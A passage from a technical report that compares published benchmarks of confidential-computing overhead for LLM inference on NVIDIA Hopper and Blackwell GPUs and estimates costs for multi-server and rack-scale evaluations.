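| H200 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 2.3% | 5.6 ms | 0.6% |

The reported overhead of below 7% for most typical requests matches the H100 results, but half of the H200 results are higher. For the 8B model, a slower path through the host is a more likely cause than a faster chip, because the two GPUs sat in different servers and both produced about 132 tokens per second with confidential mode off.

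Zhu and colleagues also conclude that longer texts reduce the overhead, but their data show only a tiny effect. On the H100, the 8B model lost 7.2% on texts of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% on texts of 501 to 1,500. On the H200, the 14B model's loss rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.4%. With one request and texts this short, a longer text hardly lengthens a decode step, so it could reduce the overhead only slightly.

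The wait for the first token grew more than the time between tokens. For the two smaller models, that wait rose by 18 to 26%, or only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

A year later, *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, reported similar losses for Llama 2 7B on an H100 with vLLM 0.8.5. The overhead fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as the batch and the prompts grew. The researchers rented separate confidential and ordinary machines from Microsoft Azure, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the machines.

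### Why the July 2026 figures are higher

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, report much larger throughput gaps on single H100s rented from Google Cloud. The gap was 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

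Part of the difference comes from dividing the throughput gap by the confidential throughput rather than the normal one. As a share of normal throughput, the overhead was 15.0% for Mistral-7B, which fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fell from 994 to 820.

Those runs also overloaded the server. Mistral-7B received 10 requests per second. The average request waited 280 seconds for its first token and finished 35 seconds later, at 28.5 tokens per second, so the answers were about 1,000 tokens long. At 1,459 tokens per second, the server could finish only about 1.5 such answers per second. By the same calculation, Qwen3-30B-A3B could finish one answer per second while receiving five requests. The queue therefore grew throughout the test, and the reported increases of 22% and 28% in time to first token mostly reflect a longer queue. The runs still measured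 the server's maximum throughput, so the 15.0% and 17.5% throughput figures are usable.

A second set of runs, with a fixed number of requests in progress, supports these findings. With 100 requests, Mistral-7B completed 1.54 per second with confidential mode off and 1.32 with it on, a loss of 14%. Qwen3-30B-A3B levelled off at 1.01 per second with the mode off and 0.84 with it on, a loss of 17%. The confidential server reached its limit at 32 requests and the ordinary one at about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with confidential mode on and 2.9 seconds with it off. This sevenfold gap is a poor measure of the slowdown from encryption, because the confidential server had started to queue requests and the ordinary one had not.

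The remaining overhead is two to four times what the earlier H100 studies found. Wang and colleagues don't name the serving software and did no profiling, so the cause is uncertain. At 28.5 tokens per second, a decode step of Mistral-7B took 35 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues' slightly larger model took 7.6 milliseconds with one request, and a batch of about 50 should not make a step that much longer. Confidential mode then added 4.6 milliseconds per step, eight times what Zhu and colleagues measured with one request. Software that sends many separate commands, or stops to wait for small copies, would explain both the slow steps and the large added time. Very long prompts could also explain the slow steps, but they explain the added time less easily.

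Newer software may also show a larger percentage overhead. vLLM made asynchronous scheduling its default only after versions 0.5.4 and 0.8.5. In Yin and Wang's test of vLLM 0.22.1 on an H200, the overhead was 11.2% with that feature and 1.3% without it. An evaluator who repeats a 2024 benchmark on current software could therefore measure a larger overhead even if the server is now faster both with and without confidential computing.

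The 31 to 41% loss that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported on an H100 came from swapping models in and out of the GPU, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.

### Unadapted software on Blackwell

The largest model in any of these tests is Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters. Verma and Drean ran it with vLLM 0.21.0 and driver 595.71.05, using tensor parallelism over eight B300s:

| Load | Increase in inter-token latency | Decode throughput lost |
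|---|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompts | 118% | 48% |
| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% | 48% |
| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% | 37% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% | 30% |

The latency and throughput columns do not quite match. A latency increase of 118% corresponds to a throughput loss of 54%, which is the figure Verma and Drean give for one request in their separate comparison of four and eight GPUs. They don't explain the difference. Either way, an evaluator who sends questions one at a time would need about twice as many GPU-hours.

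The paper concludes that the overhead falls steadily as concurrency rises. But prompt length changed along with concurrency in this table, and longer prompts also reduce the overhead. In the paper's comparison of four and eight GPUs, the eight-GPU server still lost 32% with 128 concurrent requests, so going from 32 requests to 128 seems not to have reduced the overhead. The paper recommends planning for a loss of 25 to 30% on a busy Blackwell server with unadapted software, and about 14% on Hopper.

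A test on one GPU isolates text length better. Verma and Drean ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on a B300 with vLLM 0.22.0 and eight concurrent requests. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, throughput fell from 569 to 444 tokens per second, a loss of 22%. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512, it fell from 272 to 242, a loss of 11%. Divided into the batch of eight, these rates give the average time per step, including the share spent on prefill:

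- Short texts: 14.1 ms with the mode off and 18.0 ms with it on, so 4.0 ms more.
- Long texts: 29.4 ms with the mode off and 33.0 ms with it on, so 3.6 ms more.

Confidential mode added nearly the same time in both cases. Longer texts halved the overhead because they doubled the length of the step.

Yin and Wang tested a wider range of models on single B300s with vLLM and driver 595.58.03:

| Model | Type | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead |
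|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | Mixture of experts | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dense | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% |

In the GPT-OSS-120B test, requests arrived at a fixed rate that the server could handle in either mode. Output therefore depended on the arrival rate, so the 1.1% does not measure capacity. An evaluator with a long list of questions would send them as fast as the server could take them, and the tests in the other rows are closer to that.

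Yin and Wang attribute the higher overhead of mixture-of-experts models to more frequent small exchanges between processor and GPU. For the two Gemma models, shorter steps are enough to explain it, because a similar delay takes up a larger share of a shorter step. The dense model ran with 128 concurrent requests. If the mixture-of-experts model did too, confidential mode added nearly the same delay to both, 9.0 milliseconds to the dense model's 54-millisecond step and 8.8 to the other's 23-millisecond step. The delay differed more between the two Qwen models, at 5.8 milliseconds for the dense one and 7.9 for the mixture of experts, so extra exchanges may play some part there.

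Confidential mode slowed two other models more, each running on a single B300. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 36 to 41% of its speed (a slowdown by a factor of 1.56 to 1.69) on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. GLM-4.7-Flash, which uses speculative decoding, lost 23 to 59%.

The same paper reports overheads of 13%, 21.5% and 26% for Qwen3.6-27B on the same type of GPU. The 26% comes from a profiling test in which Yin and Wang counted only the period when the server was warm and fully loaded, and throughput fell from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. They explain that the 13% is an average over a whole benchmark, including its start-up, when confidential mode makes less difference. The much lower speed without confidential mode in that benchmark, 3,302 tokens per second, is consistent with this. The 21.5% comes from the scheduling test. A long evaluation keeps the server full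 for hours, so the higher figures are the better guide for unadapted vLLM.

### Adapted software on Blackwell

NVIDIA published the largest sweep with adapted software. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, stored at one byte per parameter, on a B300 server with SGLang 0.5.12, driver 595.71.05 and the two code changes for confidential mode. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

| Concurrent requests | Overhead, prompts of 1,024 tokens | Overhead, prompts of 8,192 tokens |
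|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The post advertises 98% of normal performance in its headline and "up to" 98% in its text, but only two of the fourteen results reach that level. The average loss is 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary. NVIDIA's separate product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, more carefully describes supported configurations as designed for near-native speed, with results that depend on the workload, platform and configuration.

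NVIDIA leaves out some details that an evaluator would need. It gives throughput per GPU but not the number of GPUs or how it divided the model among them. The weights alone need about 400 GB, so NVIDIA must have used at least two B300s. It lists time to first token among the metrics it collected but reports no values. It also doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so the fall from 7.5% at 128 requests to 4.6% at 256 could be noise.

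Asad and Grunseid's more detailed runs of MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s show a similar pattern. They used an adapted branch of SGLang, driver 595.71.05 and eight-way tensor parallelism, and kept the production defaults, including overlapping steps and CUDA graphs. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, they measured no slowdown at up to 8 concurrent requests, and slowdowns of 3.4% at 16 and 5.4% at both 64 and 128.

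The length of the answers made more difference than concurrency did. With 32 requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the overhead fell from 14.4% to 1.1% as the answers grew:

| Answer length (tokens) | Mode off (tokens/s) | Mode on (tokens/s) | Overhead | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 25 ms |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 30 ms |
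| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 9 ms |

The 1.1% figure is too low, because repeated runs of the same configuration gave 2.8% and 3.6%. It is safer to say that the loss fell from about 14% to about 3% in this sweep. The result for 1,024 tokens also varied, and another run of the same configuration lost 5.2%.

The last column divides the length of an answer by the throughput in each mode. At 1,701 tokens per second, the server finishes a 256-token answer every 150 milliseconds on average. In confidential mode, at 1,456 tokens per second, it finishes one every 176 milliseconds. For 2,048-token answers, confidential mode added 23 to 30 milliseconds across the repeated runs. The added time on this server was therefore about 25 milliseconds per request at both answer lengths.

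### Why larger batches help in one case and hurt in the other

Verma and Drean advise operators to use large batches because the overhead falls as concurrency rises, but in the adapted tests the overhead rose with concurrency. Both results are correct because the two kinds of software lose time in different places.

Confidential computing delays every decode step in unadapted software. A larger batch makes each step longer, so the delay takes up a smaller share of it. This stops helping once the delay grows with the batch, as it did when unadapted SGLang served Qwen3-8B. Such growth would also explain why Kimi K2.6 still lost about 30% on a busy server.

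Adapted software removes most of the delay per step. Asad and Grunseid attribute the rest to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, especially the all-reduces during prefill. They write that as the batch grows, more encrypted data moves between the GPUs and communication takes up a larger share of each step, until that share levels off.

Their own measurements fit a simpler description, in which confidential mode adds a fixed delay D to each request. If T is the server's normal time per request, then:

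L = D ÷ (T + D)

A server with a larger batch finishes more requests per second, so T is smaller and the same delay takes a larger share. The runs with different answer lengths suggest a D of about 25 milliseconds. The concurrency runs played no part in that estimate, apart from sharing one configuration, so they can test it:

| Concurrent requests | Normal time per request | Predicted overhead | Measured overhead |
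|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,859 ms | 0.2% | −2.3% |
| 8 | 2,296 ms | 1.1% | −0.4% |
| 16 | 1,203 ms | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 32 | 796 ms | 3.0% | 4.8% (repeated: 2.8% and 3.6%) |
| 64 | 491 ms | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 128 | 339 ms | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Single runs vary by about two percentage points, and the prediction is never off by much more than that.

Results with longer prompts suggest that encrypted prefill traffic did not cause the delay. The GPUs exchange data for every token of the prompt, so a delay caused by this traffic should grow with prompt length. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, four times as long, it should have reached about 100 milliseconds and cut throughput by 19%, but Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 3.9%, or 17 milliseconds per request. With prompts of 32,768 tokens, they measured no loss. NVIDIA's server also lost less on long prompts than on short ones when handling 16 or more requests.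 If the traffic were the cause, splitting MiniMax over four GPUs instead of eight should also have reduced the loss with short answers, but the loss was 15%, about the same as with eight.

One result supports Asad and Grunseid. In their comparison of ways to divide a model, with overlapping turned off, MiniMax's added time grew with prompt length, from about 23 to 96 milliseconds per request, while Qwen3.5-397B's stayed between about 15 and 37 milliseconds. So encrypted traffic may matter in some configurations.

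The fixed delay probably comes from starting a request, because confidential mode slows sending the prompt to the GPU, launching the prefill and reading back the first token. The delay also appears on a single GPU, where there are no links between GPUs to encrypt. When Asad and Grunseid ran Nemotron-3-Super on one B200, the first token arrived on average 33 to 60 milliseconds later with confidential mode on. Recording the prefill as a CUDA graph cut the wait for the first token from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds with 16 requests and confidential mode off. Confidential mode still added 25 to 64 milliseconds, depending on concurrency. Some of that added delay is time in a queue, so these figures don't measure D directly. A trace of one request's prefill in each mode would show where the time goes.

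Evaluators still benefit from large batches, even though overhead rises with batch size. On eight B200s in confidential mode, MiniMax produced 177 tokens per second with one request and 5,717 with 128, about 32 times as many. A 5% loss at the larger batch size is small compared with that gain. Answer length matters more for planning. Short answers lose the most speed in adapted software, and long chains of reasoning lose very little.

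### Do larger models lose less?

Several of these studies report that the overhead shrinks as the model grows. Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B, each on one H200. They don't report the load or the serving software for either test. The larger model must have been compressed, since at two bytes per parameter its weights would take up 140 of the card's 141 GB. Still, a smaller loss is expected for the larger model, because a dense model with nine times as many parameters takes far longer per step.

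Zhu and colleagues' near-zero result for a 70B model is weaker evidence than it looks, because a slow server can make the overhead look small just as a large model can. They compressed the weights to 4 bits with a library called bitsandbytes, and the model then produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 403 milliseconds. Reading 35 GB of weights at that card's 3.9 TB per second takes about 9 milliseconds, so the software ran about 45 times slower than the memory allowed. Their 14B model showed a delay of 0.7 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 403-millisecond step but would be an overhead of 7% in a 9-millisecond step.

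The number of parameters is also the wrong measure of size for a mixture of experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has more parameters than Qwen3.6-27B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it runs faster and loses a larger share of its speed. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on the H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral-7B, and its steps were shorter, at about 20 milliseconds against 35. They suggest from this that larger models may need more spare capacity, but Qwen3-30B-A3B was the smaller model when measured by step time.

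A faster GPU, like a smaller model, raises the percentage overhead because the delays make up a larger share of the running time. Yin and Wang report that a workload that lost about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26% on the B300, though the B300 needed a newer build of vLLM. As GPUs get faster, the overhead will grow for software that hasn't been adapted to confidential computing, unless the delays also shrink.

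The advantage of size can disappear once a model needs several GPUs. Splitting the work among them shortens each step, while launches on Blackwell take longer and the GPUs have to wait for each other. With unadapted vLLM on B300s, Kimi K2.6 lost 30 to 57% on eight GPUs, while the dense models, with less than a thirtieth as many parameters, lost 13 to 14% on one. Losses were smaller with adapted software, but still higher on several GPUs. Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% on one B200 in the sweep up to 32 requests, while MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B mostly lost between 1 and 7% on several GPUs, and more with short answers.

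There is little evidence on adapted software for models of about a trillion parameters. Verma and Drean compared several serving programs on Kimi K2.6 and write that TensorRT-LLM can reduce the increase in token latency to about 1% "for even larger models" than Gemma. From the context they probably mean Kimi, but they don't state the concurrency or text length for that figure. If it holds under a realistic load, the results for Kimi on unadapted software reflect vLLM more than the size of the model.

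### Results by software and number of GPUs

The table gives the throughput loss for servers that kept the model in GPU memory and did not use speculative decoding. It leaves out the compressed 70B model from 2024 and the run with a capped request rate, because neither shows what a well-run server loses under full load. Where a source gives only a range, the first and last values may not correspond to the lightest and heaviest loads.

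| Software | GPUs | Model | Load | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted SGLang | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests | −0.2% to 0.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Adapted SGLang | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Adapted SGLang | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 1–128 requests, 2,048-token answers | About 0 to 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
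| Adapted SGLang | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Adapted SGLang | 8 B200 | Qwen3.5-397B | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 1.8% to 11.1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Adapted SGLang 0.5.12 | B300, number not stated | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 H100 | 8B and 14B | One request to full load | 2.3% to 6.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
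| vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 H200 | 8B and 14B | One request to full load | 6.2% to 8.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| vLLM 0.8.5 | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Several batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4% to 7.5% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| vLLM 0.22.1 | 1 H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 11.2% | Yin and Wang |
| vLLM 0.22.0 | 1 B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 requests | 33% | Asad and Grunseid |
| SGLang 0.5.13 | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
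| vLLM 0.22.0 | 1 B300 | Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests | 11% to 22% | Verma and Drean |
| vLLM | 1 B300 | Dense, 27B and 31B | Whole benchmark | 13% to 14% | Yin and Wang |
| vLLM | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests, warm server | 26% | Yin and Wang |
| vLLM | 1 B300 | Mixture of experts, 26B and 35B | Whole benchmark | 25% to 28% | Yin and Wang |
| vLLM 0.21.0 | 4 B300 | Kimi K2.6, about 1,000B | 1–128 requests | 27% to 41% | Verma and Drean |
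| vLLM 0.21.0 | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, about 1,000B | 1–128 requests | 30% to 57% | Verma and Drean |
| Not stated | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Overloaded server | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Not stated | 1 H200 | Llama 8B and 70B | Not stated | 8% and 1% | Verma and Drean |

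## Models that need more than one server

All the serving results so far come from a single server with at most eight GPUs, which is also the largest setup that confidential mode supports on most hardware. An evaluator therefore first needs to know whether the model fits on one such server.

### What fits in eight GPUs

The memory for the weights follows from the number of parameters and the precision at which the developer stores them:

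bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Eight H200s have about 1.13 TB of memory (8 × 141 GB). Eight B200s have 1.46 TB, based on the 183 GB of usable memory that Asad and Grunseid measured on one B200. Eight B300s have 2.29 TB, based on the 267 GiB that Yin and Wang observed on one B300. The table gives the number of servers that the weights alone require and, where one server is enough, the memory left over.

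| Parameters and precision | Weights | H200 servers | B200 servers | B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1 (0.63 TB left) | 1 (0.96 TB left) | 1 (1.79 TB left) |
| 1 trillion at 8 bits, or 2 trillion at 4 | 1 TB | 1 (0.13 TB left) | 1 (0.46 TB left) | 1 (1.29 TB left) |
| 3 trillion at 4 bits | 1.5 TB | 2 | 2 | 1 (0.79 TB left) |
| 1 trillion at 16 bits, or 2 trillion at 8 | 2 TB | 2 | 2 | 1 (0.29 TB left) |
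| 3 trillion at 8 bits | 3 TB | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 trillion at 16 bits | 4 TB | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 trillion at 16 bits | 6 TB | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Some of these models would fit on one server but leave too little memory to run. Four-bit formats take up more than four bits per parameter because they also store scaling factors. NVIDIA's NVFP4 adds one 8-bit factor for every 16 parameters, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per parameter. At that size, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 1.125 TB, which leaves about 3 GB free on an H200 server.

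The KV cache has to fit in what remains. For a model with ordinary attention, each token of text adds:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value. In a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each token adds about 0.25 MB to the cache, so an 8,192-token conversation takes 2 GB and 128 of them take 258 GB. That just fits beside 2 TB of weights on a B300 server, with little room for the software's working memory. An H200 server holding 1 TB of weights has room for about 60 such conversations at most. Some large models compress the cache several-fold, which makes room for many more.

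Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't place those models in the table. They can't infer a model's size from the company's cluster either. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, but that total includes training and many copies of the model. For planning, an evaluator only needs the developer to say how many GPUs one copy occupies.

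A developer could compress a model further to fit it on one server, but the evaluator would then test the compressed version, which may behave differently from the one the public uses. Keeping some of the weights in main memory is worse, because every decode step would have to copy them through the bounce buffer.

Fine-tuning can need several servers even when inference needs only one. Training all the weights with Adam, the usual method, commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 16 TB, or at least seven B300 servers. LoRA needs little more than the frozen weights and some working memory, so it may still fit on one server.

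### The path between two servers

On ordinary servers, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly, using a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. The data don't pass through the processor or main memory, so a GPU in one server can send data to a GPU in another with little delay.

Confidential mode blocks this. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible, rather than placing it in the separate list of features that a later release might enable. It was still blocked on Asad and Grunseid's B200s in June 2026. The data have to take a longer route:

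1. The sending GPU encrypts the data into a bounce buffer, and a processor core decrypts them into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
2. Software in that virtual machine encrypts the data again for the network and copies them to a second bounce buffer, which the Linux kernel manages for network traffic.
3. The network card sends the encrypted data to the other server.
4. The confidential virtual machine there copies the data into its private memory and decrypts them.
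5. A processor core encrypts them once more for the receiving GPU, which fetches and decrypts them.

The customer has to encrypt the network traffic in steps 2 to 4, for example with an encrypted tunnel between the two virtual machines, because NVIDIA's mode does not cover the network and NCCL does not encrypt its traffic. Without encryption, the host's operator could read the model's intermediate results and perhaps reconstruct the questions from them. Each virtual machine should also check the other's attestation report before they agree on keys. Trusted I/O could eventually restore the direct route by bringing the network card inside the protected area.

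The main Blackwell studies did not time transfers between servers. Asad and Grunseid describe the route but treat these transfers as out of scope, and Yin and Wang leave them for later work. On Hopper, Wang and colleagues leave even the comparison of one GPU with several to future research. The overhead of transfers between servers therefore has to be estimated from measurements inside single servers.

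In one of those measurements, Yin and Wang disabled NVLink, and NCCL fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB/s, a thousandth of the speed of an encrypted copy to the GPU. They do not explain the gap. One possible cause is that without direct transfer, NCCL has the GPU write into pinned main memory, which can be slow in confidential mode. Software that copied the data explicitly, in large blocks, might avoid the problem.

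### An estimate for two servers

Suppose a model passes 7,168 two-byte numbers per token from layer to layer and decodes 128 requests at once. If the engineers use pipeline parallelism, with the first half of the layers on one server and the second half on the other, each step hands over:

7,168 × 2 bytes × 128 = 1.8 MB

A handover sends 1.8 MB through two bounce buffers, one on each server. Each crossing would take about 0.2 milliseconds at 10 GB/s, but Asad and Grunseid measured only 7.2 GB/s for copies of 1 MB, and at that rate the two crossings take 0.5 milliseconds. Encrypting and decrypting for the network adds about 0.25 milliseconds if one core on each server works at 13.9 GB/s, the limit they measured. The total is roughly 0.8 milliseconds, excluding the network's own delay and the kernel's copying.

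The engineers could shorten the handover by having each of the eight GPUs send an eighth of the data, since each GPU has its own encrypted session. Each piece would be 229 KB, and a copy of about that size takes 53 microseconds. If the network encryption were also spread over eight cores, a handover would take about 0.14 milliseconds.

Tensor parallelism across the two servers would need far more exchanges. With 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer, the servers would exchange partial sums 120 times per step. Even if each server first sums its own GPUs' results over NVLink, every exchange carries 1.8 MB in each direction.

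The next table compares the two splits, assuming that a step normally takes 40 milliseconds. For comparison, MiniMax-M2.7, a much smaller model, averaged about 21 milliseconds per step with 128 requests on eight B200s. All the table's figures are estimates for servers that do nothing else during an exchange.

| How the data travel | One exchange | Pipeline split: added time and overhead | Every layer split: added time and overhead |
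|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs share the transfer | 0.14 ms | 0.14 ms, 0.3% | 17 ms, 30% |
| One GPU sends everything | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms, 2% | 93 ms, 70% |
| NCCL's fallback at 10 MB/s | 180 ms | 180 ms, 82% | 22 s, over 99% |

The slowdown from a pipeline split looks tolerable if the software avoids the slow fallback. The second server also has to return the chosen tokens to the first, but that message is about 512 bytes and should add little more than the fixed delay of two small copies. A model on three servers needs two handovers per step instead of one.

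Much of the pipeline's delay may not reduce throughput. Engineers normally keep at least two batches in a two-stage pipeline, because otherwise each server would sit idle while the other worked. One batch can then move between servers while both compute on others. But the transfers need their own worker thread, because copies block in confidential mode.

Long prompts should not overload a pipeline either. In Asad and Grunseid's run of MiniMax-M2.7 with 32,768-token prompts, the server processed about 18,500 prompt tokens per second. At 14 KB per token, passing them to the next stage would require about 270 MB/s, or 3% of what one GPU's encrypted path can carry.

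Splitting every layer across servers looks impractical. The model can't start the next layer until the servers' partial results are summed, so there is little other work to do during the wait. Small batches don't solve the problem, because each copy has a fixed delay. With one request, each message is only 14 KB, but copying it still takes more than 30 microseconds. Two copies in each of 120 exchanges add about 8 milliseconds per token, excluding network time, while MiniMax-M2.7 normally produced a whole token in 5.8 milliseconds.

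Expert parallelism across servers has the same weakness, because every mixture-of-experts layer sends tokens to their experts and back. Asad and Grunseid's advice to prefer expert parallelism over tensor parallelism therefore applies only within a server. The most promising arrangement is tensor or expert parallelism inside each server, where NVLink carries the traffic, and pipeline parallelism between servers. Timing a single 1.8 MB handover with the actual serving software would be worthwhile before renting several servers for a long evaluation.

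Some operators also use several servers for a model that fits on one. They run prefill and decode on different machines and send each request's KV cache from one to the other, usually with GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid say this is harder to integrate in confidential mode, but they did not measure it. In the example above, an 8,192-token prompt produces a 2 GB cache. Each crossing would take about 0.2 seconds through one GPU's encrypted path, or at best 25 milliseconds if the cache were split evenly across eight GPUs. The transfer happens once per request, so it could be a small part of the total time for a long answer. An evaluator can also avoid it by running both phases on the same server.

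Servers that train copies of the same model exchange much more data, because they have to combine their gradients at every step. A trillion two-byte gradients take up 2 TB, and a server would need 25 seconds to send them once through eight encrypted paths at 10 GB/s each. With LoRA, the servers would exchange far less data. In either case, a few large messages should work better than many small ones, as they did in Lee and colleagues' emulation.

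### Separate copies on separate servers

A model that fits on one server doesn't need to be split across several, however large the evaluation is. The evaluator can run a complete copy on each of several servers and divide the questions among them. Ten servers should deliver about ten times the throughput of one, with the same overhead from confidential mode. Each server needs its own attestation check and has to load the weights separately, but the servers can do this in parallel.

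A server's memory limit therefore matters more than the size of the evaluation. A 2-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on one B300 server, so each copy can run independently. On B200s, each copy would need two servers and depend on the untested connection between them. The B300 would be the safer choice even at a noticeably higher price per GPU.

### Racks that act as one large server

A rack-scale system avoids the network by connecting many more GPUs with NVLink. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet (2026) lists up to 13.5 TB of GPU memory for the system. That would hold a 3-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits with 7.5 TB to spare. The GB300 NVL72 has the same layout with newer GPUs, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 succeeds it.

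Such a rack still consists of separate computers. NVIDIA builds the GB200 version from 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a service called IMEX lets programs share GPU memory across the rack's separate operating systems. To protect a model that spans the rack, confidential mode has to cover all the trays the model uses and the NVLink traffic between them. If it could protect only one tray at a time, a model would be limited to four GPUs. On a GB200, those have 0.75 TB of memory in total, about half as much as an ordinary B200 server.

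It is unclear whether protection extends beyond a single server in the two Grace Blackwell racks, the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. In October 2025, a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, described the lack of confidential mode as specific to the GB10, a small Grace Blackwell chip, which implied that the GB200 supported it. But NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a draft list for confidential containers from about April 2026, included the eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers but neither rack. By May, *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server manufacturer Supermicro, advertised the GB300 NVL72 with confidential computing.

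On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems and to eight-GPU servers with its newer Rubin chips, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Google Cloud extended its support to A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 NVL72. It does not specify whether one protected job can span several trays, and it contains no performance figures. An evaluator offered an NVL72 rack should ask the provider to demonstrate encrypted NVLink between trays and attestation of every tray involved.

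NVIDIA makes a much more definite claim for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it announced at the CES trade show in January 2026. It says on its product page that confidential computing covers the full rack, and its page on confidential AI describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat called the NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with this protection across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If that was right, the Grace Blackwell racks did not have it at the time. Oracle made the Vera Rubin rack generally available in its cloud in October, but 24/7 Wall St.'s report of the launch does not mention confidential mode, so it is unclear whether customers can use the protection there.

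NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale but publishes no measurements alongside the claim. Results from eight-GPU Blackwell servers suggest this is possible. In those servers, confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to a small exchange over NVLink, so 120 exchanges would add less than 2 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 93 milliseconds in the estimate for two servers. This is only a rough guide to a rack, because 72 GPUs may behave differently from eight. The processors and GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack also communicate over NVLink-C2C, whereas the published tests used PCIe connections.

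In October NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a customer runs the whole software stack on a dedicated machine without a confidential virtual machine to shield the work from the host. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the machine's owner is outside the trusted area, but the customer's host software and administrators are inside it. This suits a developer that wants to protect its weights from a cloud provider. In an evaluation, however, the customer's administrators might be able to read the other party's secrets, which are the test questions if the developer is the customer and the weights if the evaluator is. Two parties that distrust each other should therefore check that a rack supports confidential virtual machines or containers, not only Confidential Bare Metal.

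## Trusted I/O and what it would remove

NVIDIA says Blackwell can use trusted I/O, but the 2026 benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and Yin and Wang all sent data through bounce buffers instead. Their results therefore show how the older method performs on a newer chip.

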